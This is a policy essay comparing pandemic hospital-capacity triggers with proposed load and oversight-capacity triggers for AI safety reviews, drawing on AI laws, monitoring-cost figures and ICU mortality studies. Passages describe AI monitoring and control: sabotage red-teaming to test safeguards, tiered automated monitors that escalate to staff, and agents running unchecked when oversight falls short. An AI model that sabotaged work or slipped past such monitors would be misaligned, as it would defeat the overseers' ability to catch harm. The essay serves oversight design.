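# Hospital capacity thresholds as a model for compute and serving-capacity triggers in AI safety review

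## Hospital triggers, AI capacity and safety review: the basic ideas

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments tied their restrictions to hospital figures. They picked a measure in advance, such as the share of intensive-care beds still free, and announced that they would close bars or limit the size of gatherings once it crossed a set level. Officials then had less to argue about during a surge, and the public could anticipate restrictions.

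The same method could decide when an artificial intelligence (AI) system must undergo a safety review. In such a review, people with the power to require changes or a halt conduct a structured examination of whether the system's risks remain acceptable. A capacity trigger would require a review when the amount of AI in use, or the hardware available to run it, outgrows what the last review assumed or what the overseers can check. Hospital experience can inform the design of these triggers, but nobody has yet tried them on AI, and no known AI law or published company policy contains one.

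### The Illinois rule of 2020

Illinois is a convenient first case because its rule was short. The state's July 2020 plan, *Actions to Combat a Resurgence of COVID-19*, set out a range of restrictions graded by risk, which health officials applied region by region. An October notice, *COVID 19 Resurgence Mitigations* (2020), lists the exact conditions for applying them. A region faced restrictions if its test positivity, the share of coronavirus tests coming back positive, averaged 8% or more for three days running. It also faced them if positivity rose on seven days out of ten while its hospitals showed strain, meaning either a sustained rise in admissions for COVID-like illness or fewer than 20% of intensive-care or ordinary beds free.

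So a shortage of beds was never enough by itself. Hospitals also fill up for reasons other than COVID-19. Runge, Richardson and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling robust COVID-19 intensive care unit occupancy thresholds for imposing mitigation*, calculated that patients without COVID-19 filled 44% of Chicago's intensive care unit (ICU) beds on average in 2020. Closing restaurants does little to reduce the number of these patients.

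In this example, test positivity is an *indicator*, a quantity that somebody watches. The 8% is a *threshold*, the value at which a rule requires something to happen. A *trigger* is the threshold together with the action it sets off and the person or body that must act, here the Illinois Department of Public Health.

The restrictions were harder to lift than to impose. Under the Illinois Department of Public Health's *Region 7 mitigation measures*, positivity had to average 6.5% or less for three days before the region could reopen, and between 6.5% and 8% officials kept monitoring. This gap between the level for imposing a measure and the lower level for lifting it is called *hysteresis*, and it keeps a rule from switching on and off while the figure hovers around one value. The Illinois Department of Public Health's *Public health officials announce tier three resurgence mitigations take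 effect statewide Friday* lists three conditions that all had to be met to leave the strictest tier: positivity below 12%, more than 20% of beds free and a falling count of COVID-19 patients in hospital.

Restrictions begin with a fifth of the beds still empty, mainly because they reduce new infections but can't help the people who already have the virus and will need intensive care next week. Occupancy, the share of available capacity in use, therefore keeps rising for a while after restrictions begin, and any delay in responding prolongs the rise. The time between an indicator crossing its threshold and the response taking effect is the *lead time*. Runge and colleagues measured the effect of delay by simulating the autumn 2020 wave in Chicago, which had about 516 ICU beds for COVID-19 patients. With no new restrictions, demand peaked at an average of 663 beds if transmission rose moderately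 and 1,656 if it rose steeply. Waiting seven days after the threshold instead of one raised the probability of running out of beds by 10–60%, and stronger restrictions afterwards could not compensate for the delay. The model held the number of beds constant, while the real number ranged from 407 to 744, so the exact percentages apply only to the simulation, but it is hard to dispute that waiting longer raises the risk.

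The first Illinois regions to face new measures had crossed the 8% positivity threshold, but suburban Cook County and then Chicago came under them because hospital admissions were rising alongside positivity. Beds had not yet run short, but the state's health director, Ngozi Ezike, told NBC Chicago that on current trends the region "soon could face reduced hospital bed availability". Austin, Texas, also sought to act before beds ran short, by tying its alert stages to daily hospital admissions. But if a threshold is set too low, businesses close for a surge that never arrives.

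### Compute, load and oversight

AI has no single equivalent of the hospital bed. People tend to group several different quantities under the word "compute", and anyone designing a trigger has to distinguish them. The figures below are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of any company.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). If all eight billion people alive did one calculation a second without stopping, they would need about 40 million years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in European law. Ten thousand AI chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would need about a month.

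*Inference compute* is the computing used to run the finished model, whether for customers or for the company's own staff. Models read and write in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. By a common rule of thumb, producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses (a parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts). With 100 billion parameters in use, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. A service giving a billion answers a day would use 10^25 FLOP in 50 days, as much as it took to train the model, and the total would keep growing after that.

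*Serving capacity* is the most model use that a provider's hardware can support at once, like the number of beds in a hospital. *Served load* is the use actually taking place, like the number of patients in those beds. Suppose a provider's data centres can produce 10 million tokens a second, and an AI agent, a model working through a task on its own with software tools, uses 50 tokens a second. The provider could run 200,000 agents at once. If 60,000 are running, occupancy is 30%, and over a full day those agents run for a total of 1.44 million agent-hours.

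The hospital comparison is weaker here, because a full ICU harms patients directly, whereas a full data centre mostly makes customers wait. The shortage that can affect safety is in *oversight capacity*: the people, monitoring systems and expertise available to check what AI systems do. Suppose AI agents run for a total of 1.44 million hours a day, and automatic monitors pass one agent-hour in a thousand to a human reader. If each case takes half an hour, the reading takes 720 hours a day, or 90 people on eight-hour shifts. If the number of agents then doubles but the number of readers doesn't, half the flagged cases go unread while the hardware is still only 60% busy.

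Every safety review also makes an assumption about how much use it covers, whether or not the reviewers write it down. The *reviewed load limit* is the highest served load at which the reviewers state that their conclusions hold. If that limit were 80,000 parallel agents in the example, a sensible trigger would fire below 80,000, because the load may keep growing while the new review is under way.

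### What AI law counts today

Existing laws use numbers to identify the AI developers who owe special duties, but these are not capacity thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text consolidated to 27 July 2026, keeps that figure and lets the European Commission amend it as technology changes. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, including its number of registered users. This user count is the closest the Act comes to measuring use, though it gives little indication of how heavily each person uses the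 model.

Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test, or of learning that they will meet it, according to the text of Article 52 reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The two weeks can therefore begin before the model meets the test. Once a model counts as a systemic risk, its provider must evaluate it, test it against attack, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, according to Foo's (2025) Reuters article, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*.

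The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed other parts of the Act but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

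Three American states have adopted similar rules, with a higher compute threshold and an added revenue test. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which the law firm ZwillGen describes as those with annual gross revenues over $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, under the statutory definition given in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

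New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. An earlier version defined large developers by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments switched the definition to revenue and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

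The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. The act also separates large frontier developers from the rest, and its definition of catastrophic risk opens with the same words as California's (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

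Compute and revenue determine which developers these laws cover, but they have much less effect on when a system is reviewed again. Training compute changes little after release unless the developer trains the model further, and the revenue test covers a full past calendar year. The state laws usually require new work when a developer launches a new or substantially modified model, when a serious incident occurs, or on a set date. If a developer launched a model with 10,000 agents running in parallel and served 200,000 a year later, the training compute figure would be the same on both dates. The developer's own safety framework may call for another review, but no statute sets a load at which one is required.

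### The missing duty on inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) reports a similar finding from a survey of three regimes: the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the United Kingdom's emerging voluntary code. All three attach duties to training compute and none to inference.

The survey's comparison leaves out California, New York and Illinois, and "silent on inference" would be too strong for at least two of those states. New York requires large developers to explain how they review risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The Illinois law also covers risks from internal use, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). These provisions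 cover models in use, which a training threshold does not, but they don't measure how much the models are used. New York's list of definitions doesn't include "extensively", so each developer must judge when its own use qualifies. A load threshold could replace that word.

Ansari worries mainly that a model can become more capable without further training by spending more compute on each problem, either reasoning longer or trying many answers. This is one of several ways around a training threshold. A capacity trigger addresses a slightly different concern, growth in total use, which can increase tenfold while each copy of the model stays equally capable. Both kinds of growth increase inference compute, so a raw total would not distinguish between them.

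Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference, and fifteen of them already have a commercial technical basis in production, so a lack of tools is probably not the obstacle. However, the ratings assume a cooperative provider. Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a state-level deployer with strong capabilities.

### Earlier comparisons with the pandemic

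In 2020, within months of the arrival of COVID-19, AI safety researchers were drawing lessons from it about "slow takeoff", a scenario in which AI transforms the economy over years, so that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Many people find this scenario reassuring because it leaves time to learn from early failures, heed warnings and agree that a problem exists. The pessimists pointed out that the pandemic had offered the same opportunities. Countries had the experience of SARS to learn from, and Western countries had at least a month's notice while the virus spread in China, but most of them did not use that time to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. If institutions do not act on warnings, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one.

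The main objection was that COVID-19 and AI develop on different timescales. Most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, which was too slow for a virus but would be ample if AI gave several years' notice. Some critics added that a virus that appears suddenly is more like a fast takeoff. The objection has some weight as a reply to general pessimism, but it came with the concession that gradual change in AI may never produce a crisis like the one that finally pushed governments to act in March 2020. For a capacity trigger, this concession matters more than the objection, because a threshold agreed beforehand is more useful when no emergency will force a decision.

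The comparison reached a wider audience in March 2023, when Vox published Sigal Samuel's article *The case for slowing down AI*. Samuel credited it to Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra imagined three routes to AI that could automate all the work of advancing science and the economy: a spike over the next two years, an 18-year pause with the same spike at the end, or steady improvement over 20 years. Cotra preferred the third and likened it to the early pandemic advice to "flatten the curve". Quarantine had spread out infections so that hospitals could cope. On this argument, more investment in safety would slow AI down enough for society to adapt.

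That is a case for slower development, but it contains no trigger, since Samuel and Cotra named no indicator to watch and no level at which somebody must act. They probably could not have, because nobody knows how to measure a society's capacity to adapt. Oversight capacity is much narrower, and a company can at least count its reviewers and the cases they leave unread.

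## Choosing what to measure

Hospitals and data centres can both run out of capacity, but hospital beds are for people who have already been harmed, while AI chips produce activity and their owners want them fully used. A rule that copied the Illinois condition literally, requiring a review whenever less than 20% of a provider's hardware stood idle, would mostly catch companies that plan their purchases well. It would also miss a provider that doubled its hardware and its customers together, because occupancy would stay the same while AI activity doubled.

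The responses also differ, because closing bars slows infection directly, while a safety review does not by itself slow the growth in load. If the load keeps growing during the review, the finished assessment will describe a smaller system than the one then running. A capacity trigger therefore resembles a hospital trigger only if somebody can hold the load steady until the review ends.

An AI provider can reduce its load faster than health officials could. It decides how many agents its hardware runs and can turn new work away the same day, whereas health officials could influence infections only through the behaviour of millions of people, and then had to wait for admissions to fall. But a provider may be slower to notice trouble than doctors, who can see a full ward, because the harm from an unwatched agent may fall on somebody who has never heard of the provider.

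### Three candidate indicators

| Indicator | What it tracks | Who can measure it | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed serving capacity | The most use the hardware could support at once | The provider; outsiders can estimate it from chip deliveries or a site's power supply | When hardware sits idle, software becomes more efficient, or the owner moves chips between training and serving |
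| Served load | The use actually taking place, for example agent-hours per day | The provider, from its own logs; outsiders need access to those logs | When agents move to riskier tasks but the number of hours stays the same |
| Served load relative to oversight capacity | Whether checking keeps up with activity | The provider, if it records flagged cases and reviewers' hours; an auditor with the same records | When reviewers rush, or when the monitors flag fewer cases than they should |

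Installed capacity is the easiest of these for an outsider to check, and the revoked US executive order on AI used a similar measure. It required reports on computing clusters above a certain capacity per second (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). Capacity also gives early warning, because a provider has to install chips before it can use them. But the same chips can support very different amounts of activity. Ord points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that if each copy of a model uses 100 times more compute to reason, the hardware can run only a hundredth as many copies. The imaginary provider with room for 200,000 agents would then have room for 2,000, each of them probably more capable. An inspector couldn't tell from capacity alone which situation the provider was in.

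Measuring served load avoids guessing how much hardware is idle, but it treats all use alike. An agent that corrects spelling and an agent that can change a company's payroll each add one agent-hour per hour. Bed occupancy has the same defect. It leaves out how ill the patients are, how much nursing they need and how quickly they come and go, according to *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices*. A designer could give more weight to agents with more dangerous permissions, but this would lead to a long argument about the weights.

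Of the three measures, the ratio of served load to oversight capacity is the closest to the hospital figure, because a shortage of oversight capacity, like a shortage of hospital capacity, can hurt people. It is also the hardest to measure.

### Oversight as the equivalent of beds

The most useful terms for choosing what to measure come from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies AI that carries out AI research inside the companies that build it, but its definitions apply to customers' agents with little change. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight a process needs, and *oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it. The *oversight gap* is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight people achieve.

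In hospital terms, demand corresponds to the patients who need intensive care, capacity to the staffed beds, and achieved oversight to the care that patients receive. Capacity and achieved oversight can differ much more in AI. A hospital with empty beds rarely turns away a dying patient, but a company with idle reviewers may let its agents run unchecked because checking costs money or because nobody bothered to do it. Chan and colleagues make this point themselves. The indicator therefore has to include more than a count of reviewers.

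The gap can also widen or narrow while served load stays flat, so a provider that watched only load would miss these changes. It can widen because researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors in it, and because a company that automates research may employ fewer researchers. It can narrow because agents leave logs that human workers don't, AI tools can help with the checking, and a better model may make fewer mistakes.

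Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, several of which bear on oversight. In a red-teaming experiment, staff instruct an AI system to sabotage some work and count how often the company's safeguards catch it. This tests the capacity for oversight, but not whether anyone uses that capacity on an ordinary day. A retrospective measures what share of past AI output proved defective at each level of oversight. It tracks the oversight gap directly, but takes more effort than any other oversight metric recommended to companies. Lists of what AI systems may do without human approval are easier to compile but less informative. No single metric is adequate, so a trigger would have to rely on a cruder ratio and use the other metrics to check it.

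*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) offers a suitable ratio, C/(V × L), where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one requires, and C is the reviewer time available. Review can be substantive only if this ratio is at least one. Below that, reviewers must skip items or hurry. In the earlier example, the 90 readers supply exactly the 720 hours a day that the flagged cases need, so the ratio is one. If the number of agents doubles, it falls to one half.

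The formula is an uncalibrated hypothesis, as Naito acknowledges, but some evidence from patent offices supports its mechanism. When patent examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average. A count of unread cases would not show this decline, because the examiners still have some time for each application but do worse work in it.

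Hiring also only delays a shortfall when load keeps compounding. Naito calculates that if load grows 30% a year, doubling a fixed capacity once postpones the shortfall by 2.6 years. If load grew tenfold in a year, the same formula would give less than four months. Naito had in mind institutions such as courts and journals, which can't control how much people submit to them. An AI provider can limit its own load, so it has less excuse for letting load exceed capacity.

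Reviewer time is an optimistic measure of capacity. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how someone supervising an agent has to pursue their own goal, judge whether each step is accurate and safe, and foresee what might follow from it, all while keeping track of a large and varied stream of information. It adds that several cognitive biases get in the way. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to exercise good judgement for all 720 hours on the rota.

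*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, suggests "reviewer capacity thresholds". An organisation would work out the largest review load its staff can sustain. Above that level, it would slow its agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This is probably the closest thing to a capacity trigger in the AI literature. But the thresholds are meant to keep the review queue manageable, and crossing one does not require anyone to re-examine whether the system is still safe.

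### What monitoring costs

Most oversight of AI agents is automated, and automated monitors run on the same kind of hardware as the agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute used for monitoring at "roughly 20%" of the inference compute that the company monitors. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more sophisticated automated investigators, which use more compute. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI pages its staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

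The 20% figure is one company's estimate for particular work, and OpenAI says the compute needed for monitoring varies substantially between workloads. At the time, the system covered training by reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above a certain capability used tools. For Astra, the strongest model, it covered all tool use. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said the figure relates to internal research. A customer-facing service with simpler tasks might need much less. The figure also excludes the time people spend answering alerts.

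If every 100 units of agent work need roughly 20 units of monitoring, monitors take up about a sixth of the hardware. The provider with room for 200,000 agents could then run only about 167,000 with monitoring, and any agents beyond that would displace monitors. Monitoring uses idle chips when occupancy is low, but it competes with paying customers when occupancy is high, so a full data centre can affect safety.

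### Evidence that patients die more often when hospitals fill

Hospital capacity thresholds are based on the belief that strain on hospitals kills people. Several studies support this, but the most widely quoted numbers come from one of the weaker study designs.

In November 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a federal task force's analysis, *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, by French, Hulse and colleagues. It compared intensive care unit (ICU) occupancy with excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the expected number, between July 2020 and July 2021. Its statistical model, which controlled for differences between states, predicted about 12,000 additional excess deaths (95% confidence interval 8,623 to 17,294) two weeks after national ICU occupancy reached 75%, and 80,000 (53,576 to 132,765) two weeks after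 it reached 100%.

That steep curve is a strong argument for acting early, but the study's design can't separate the effects of hospital strain from those of the epidemic itself. A large wave of infection fills beds and also kills people who would have died even in a well-run, half-empty hospital. French and colleagues accept that occupancy does not directly cause the deaths and treat it as a marker of wider problems, including reduced services and people staying away from hospital.

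A better test follows individual patients and adjusts for how ill they were. Bravata, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates*, did this for 8,516 COVID-19 patients in 88 US veterans' hospitals between March and August 2020. They divided the number of COVID-19 patients in each ICU by its number of beds before the pandemic. ICU patients treated when this load was between 75% and 100% had 1.67 times the hazard of death of those treated at a load of 25% or less. Above 100%, the ratio was 2.35. Between 25% and 75%, the hazard was only slightly higher, and the difference could have been due to chance.

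These results also have limits. Only 35 ICU patients fell into the highest group, and the confidence interval for the 2.35 estimate runs from 1.25 to 4.39. About 94% of all patients were men. High load was most common in March and April, when doctors knew least about the disease, although the analysis adjusted for the month of diagnosis. Patients on general wards showed no steady gradient.

Swiss data show a similar pattern. Estimated 40-day survival was 81.5% at 50% ICU occupancy and 81.0% at 70%, then fell to 78.2% at 80%, according to *Survival among people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Switzerland*. An earlier study of 82,280 high-risk patients in 83 German hospitals put the tipping point at 92.5% bed occupancy, as Cambridge Judge Business School reported in *Researchers identify the safety tipping point at which hospitals fail* (2014). In *Stress on the Ward*, Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes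 explain why the damage might begin suddenly. Hospitals have reserves and escalation procedures that absorb extra work, but once these are exhausted, front-line staff have to ration care while stress makes them more prone to error.

Not every wave followed this pattern. *COVID-19-specific Prefectural Hospital Bed Utilization Rate* (Kimura, Hosozawa and colleagues, 2025) examined 58,175 patients in Japan over three years. The odds of dying were 2.16 times as high when at least 75% of a prefecture's COVID-19 beds were full as when under 25% were. But the ratio was 3.81 in the fourth wave, and there was no clear association in the first two waves or the seventh. Adjusting for how sick patients were on arrival weakened the overall result, but the adjustment may remove some of the real effect, since people who wait for a bed arrive sicker.

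The Japanese result suggests that AI thresholds should not be permanent, since a new model can presumably change how much harm a given load does, just as a new variant can for a given hospital occupancy. The occupancy figure also depends on which beds are counted. The Swiss threshold of 70% of all available beds corresponded to about 85% of certified beds, and the veterans' hospitals could exceed 100% only because the researchers held the number of beds fixed. ACP Hospitalist's *One in five COVID-19 deaths during delta wave* (2024) describes a more careful index, which weighted patients by severity before dividing by capacity. Using it, researchers attributed about 7,375 deaths in 620 US hospitals to strain.

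### Does AI harm rise with load?

Total harm almost certainly grows with use, other things being equal. Suppose one answer in ten million causes serious harm. Testers who check 10,000 answers have a 99.9% chance of finding none of these, while a service that gives a billion answers a day will cause about 100 serious harms daily. If use grows tenfold, so does the number of harms, even though the model is no worse.

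In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic version in which some requests are far more dangerous than others. For each request, they estimated the probability that the model would respond badly, even if it usually refused. They found that the highest probability in a batch of requests grows predictably with the size of the batch, and used this to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times more requests than they had tested. Their forecasts had sizeable errors, and they assumed that real users send the same kinds of request as the testers. Still, the study is good evidence that a small test can miss failures that appear at scale.

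The hospital studies found that each patient was more likely to die when the unit was full. The equivalent claim for AI is that each agent-hour becomes more dangerous as load outgrows oversight, but no published study appears to measure this. The claim is plausible, since the patent examiners became less careful under pressure and reviewers of AI work probably would too. A company could test it by using the retrospectives that Chan and colleagues propose to compare busy weeks with quiet ones and see whether more defects escaped when reviewers had less time. Until someone does this, no AI threshold will have the kind of support that the Swiss data give the 70% threshold for hospitals.

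### The dispute over compute

The debate over whether compute is a good sign of risk has so far concerned training compute, which existing laws use. Heim and Koessler defend it as a first filter. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more damage and will probably attract more users. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and the company that rents out the hardware can verify it. A training compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute usually gets a worse model. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and would use evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs.

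Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that compute is too loosely related to risk to serve as a threshold, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) sets out the case. Better data, later fine-tuning and new designs can improve a model without much more compute. For example, Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. Risk also depends on where people use a model and what safety work went into it. A fixed threshold also gives developers an incentive to stay just below it. Cohere accepts thresholds in medicine and aviation, where the measure, such as low birth weight, has a direct and well-documented relationship with harm.

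Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks how little is required of an initial filter. They concede that more efficient training gradually weakens the link between compute and capability, but regulators can update the threshold. This reply seems right for a filter. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary evaluation, and a small model that outperforms an older large one mainly shows that the threshold needs revising. Hooker's standard of evidence is a greater problem for capacity triggers, because nobody has documented how AI harm varies with load. Capacity triggers are defensible only if, like the filter, they start a review without deciding its outcome.

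A different difficulty is that inference compute can substitute for training compute. In an earlier version of his argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord estimated that using ten times more inference compute on a task often improves performance as much as three to ten times more training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then match one trained with 10^27 if its user used 10,000 times more inference compute. Some techniques stop helping well before that point, but developers have been raising the limit. Ord argues that adding inference to the legal threshold wouldn't easily fix this, because the law would shift from regulating dangerous objects to regulating dangerous uses of objects. This objection is weaker for a capacity trigger, which is meant to respond to use, but developers would no longer have a figure they could calculate just once.

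*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) gives four reasons why rules based on inference compute would be insufficient for advanced agents. One is that researchers understand much less about how capability grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the relationship varies by task and model. This doesn't rule out a load trigger, which only has to detect when a deployment has grown beyond what its last review covered and doesn't have to predict capability.

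Several parties may also run the same agent in parallel without knowing about each other, which raises the chance that one copy finds a harmful shortcut. The provider of a hosted model can add up its use across all the customers on the provider's hardware. That total isn't available for a model whose weights anyone can download, and a load trigger on providers would miss much of its use.

Osogami also doubts that anyone can say where one run of inference ends, since an agent may store its results for another agent to pick up later. Counting agent-hours per day avoids having to define a run. But it doesn't capture the value of stored work, so an agent that starts from last week's compute-heavy reasoning will appear to need less compute than it does.

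The last objection concerns agents that keep learning while they work, for which training and inference are no longer distinct. A load trigger would still detect growth, but the agents might have changed since the reviewers examined them, even at a constant load. Such systems need a second trigger based on changes to the model.

### The reviewed load limit

These arguments support the reviewed load limit, which is tied to one review and is valid only while that review's conclusions hold. The reviewers would record the limit along with the conditions it depends on. For the imaginary provider, they might approve up to 80,000 parallel agents, or 1.92 million agent-hours a day, for one model with one set of permissions. They would also require people to read one agent-hour in every thousand, which would take 120 readers at half an hour per case.

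Writing the conditions down lets a provider check the ratio of load to oversight every day. If 30 of the 120 readers left, the remaining 90 could cover only 1.44 million agent-hours, so the full limit would no longer apply, even though nobody had added an agent. The provider would have to hire more readers, run fewer agents or ask for a new review.

The main argument for such a limit is that it doesn't require the missing evidence about load and harm. A universal threshold would need something like the Swiss survival curve, but for AI. The reviewers of one system need only say how far their own evidence extends. They have some basis for this because they know how many cases they tested and how many people were watching, and the method of Jones and colleagues lets them extrapolate with known errors. Without a stated limit, readers may assume that a review of 10,000 agents also covers 200,000.

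Osogami's own proposal has a similar logic. If experience shows that agents are very safe when they take a certain number of steps without human approval, a regulator could let them take slightly more. Load could grow the same way, with each period of safe operation supporting a modest increase. In both cases, though, a series of small increases can add up to a large one, and a tipping point like the one in the German hospitals would give little warning.

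Reviewers could also choose a limit so high that it never applied, or a round number with no reasoning behind it, but an auditor can at least challenge a written number. Some dangers hardly depend on load. If a model can help somebody build a biological weapon, a single conversation may be enough, so a service with 100 users needs the same safeguards as one with 100 million. Capability tests have to address that risk before anyone measures agent-hours.

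## How hospital planners set their thresholds

A trigger has to fire some way below the reviewed load limit. Similarly, hospital planners knew roughly how many patients their ICUs could take and had to decide how far below that number to act. Many seem to have relied on expert opinion and round numbers. A few research teams calculated the margin, and the core of the calculation fits on one line.

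### The basic rule

Suppose N patients are in intensive care today and the number grows at a rate g per day. After a lead time of L days there will be N × e^(gL) patients. To keep that figure within a capacity of C beds, restrictions must start no later than when

N = C × e^(−gL)

The rule is easier to use with a doubling time. If patient numbers double every D days, then g is 0.693/D and the threshold becomes C × 2^(−L/D). The planner halves the capacity once for each doubling expected before the restrictions work. If the doubling time is 10 days and the lead time is 14, patient numbers double 1.4 times, so the threshold is about 38% of capacity. A city with 331 ICU beds would have to act at 125 patients, with 206 beds still free.

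The threshold depends only on the growth rate multiplied by the lead time, so halving either one would raise it from 38% to 62% in this example. If patient numbers doubled every five days instead, the threshold would fall to 14%, which would probably be hard for mayors to justify to restaurant owners.

Planners also need a margin because they don't know the doubling time or the lead time exactly. If the doubling time could be as short as eight days and the lead time as long as 16, the safe threshold is 25% of capacity. This margin makes them more likely to restrict people's lives for a wave that hospitals could have managed.

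People already infected when restrictions begin can take weeks to reach intensive care. Runge and colleagues put the delay from infection to symptoms at up to 14 days and the delay from symptoms to ICU admission at another 10. Patients also stay for weeks, so beds keep filling while admissions outnumber departures, even if admissions have started to fall. In the Chicago simulations, occupancy peaked about 12 days after restrictions began, whatever the threshold. Because growth slows gradually over those days, the L in the formula is best read as the number of days of unslowed growth that would produce the same peak.

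Planners can use a full epidemic model instead of assuming steady growth. *A hospital demand and capacity intervention approach for COVID-19 in the UK* (2020) uses one to find, for each rate of spread, the highest threshold that keeps hospitals within their maximum capacity. It looks for the highest because a lower one would restrict the public while usable beds stood empty.

### A French threshold and a real lockdown

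The value of C is partly a political choice. France had 77 ICU beds per million people before the pandemic and temporarily doubled that in the first wave, but only by postponing operations and exhausting its staff. In *Lockdown as a last resort option in case of COVID-19 epidemic rebound* (2021), Tran Kiem, Crépey and colleagues therefore aimed for a peak of 62 beds per million in their main scenario, which left about 1,000 beds nationwide for patients with other illnesses.

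In the simulations with a ten-day doubling time, a lockdown had to begin when COVID-19 patients occupied 29 to 30 beds per million, a little under half the target. By the basic rule, that corresponds to about 11 days of unslowed growth. The simulated lockdown cut transmission on the day it started, so a government that needed three more days to decide on a lockdown and announce it would need a lead time of 14 days, which brings the threshold back to 38%.

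The threshold can also be expressed as ICU admissions per day. In this form it varied little with the speed of the epidemic, staying between 3.0 and 3.7 admissions per million for doubling times between 8 and 20 days. When an epidemic grows quickly, admissions are high compared with the number of beds already occupied, so an admissions threshold automatically corrects for some of the growth. The threshold was more sensitive to how long patients stayed. With a ten-day doubling time, it was 3.2 admissions per million if the average ICU stay was 17.6 days, but 4.5 if it was 11.6 days.

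Acting early also shortened the lockdown. In the model, a lockdown lasted 43 days if it began at 2.1 admissions per million and 59 days if it began at 10. *COVID-19 Intervention Scenarios for a Long-term Disease Management* reports a similar result from different simulations. In those simulations, cases clearly overshot the threshold, and a high threshold gave the economy only brief periods of relief, so a low one protected hospitals better for the same amount of restriction. The argument for early action assumes that a lockdown will eventually be necessary. In the French model, 62 beds per million were enough to get through a slow epidemic, in which each infected person infected fewer than 1.2 others, without a lockdown.

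France locked down again on 30 October 2020, which gave Tran Kiem and colleagues a real case to compare with their model. ICU admissions had reached 5.9 per million a day, and hospitalisations had been doubling about every 13 days. For those conditions, the model gave a peak of about 75 occupied beds per million if the average stay was 11.6 days, and about 90 if it was 14.6. The actual peak was 76. They call the agreement excellent, but it is excellent only for the shortest stay. With the 17.6 days of their main scenario, their table implies a peak of just over 100. To get the peak right in October, a planner using the model would have had to know the length of stay in advance.

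### How Austin chose its triggers

A lockdown is the most expensive response, so a city can try milder ones first. It then needs several thresholds, and the right value for each depends on the others. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) solved this problem for the Austin metropolitan area in Texas, which has about 2.2 million people. It followed a two-stage pilot study, *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020).

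The planners started with a simulated epidemic. People in the model go from susceptible to exposed to infectious, and then recover, go to hospital or die. The model divides them into ten groups by age and medical risk. Chance affects how many people move from one state to the next each day, so every run produces a different epidemic.

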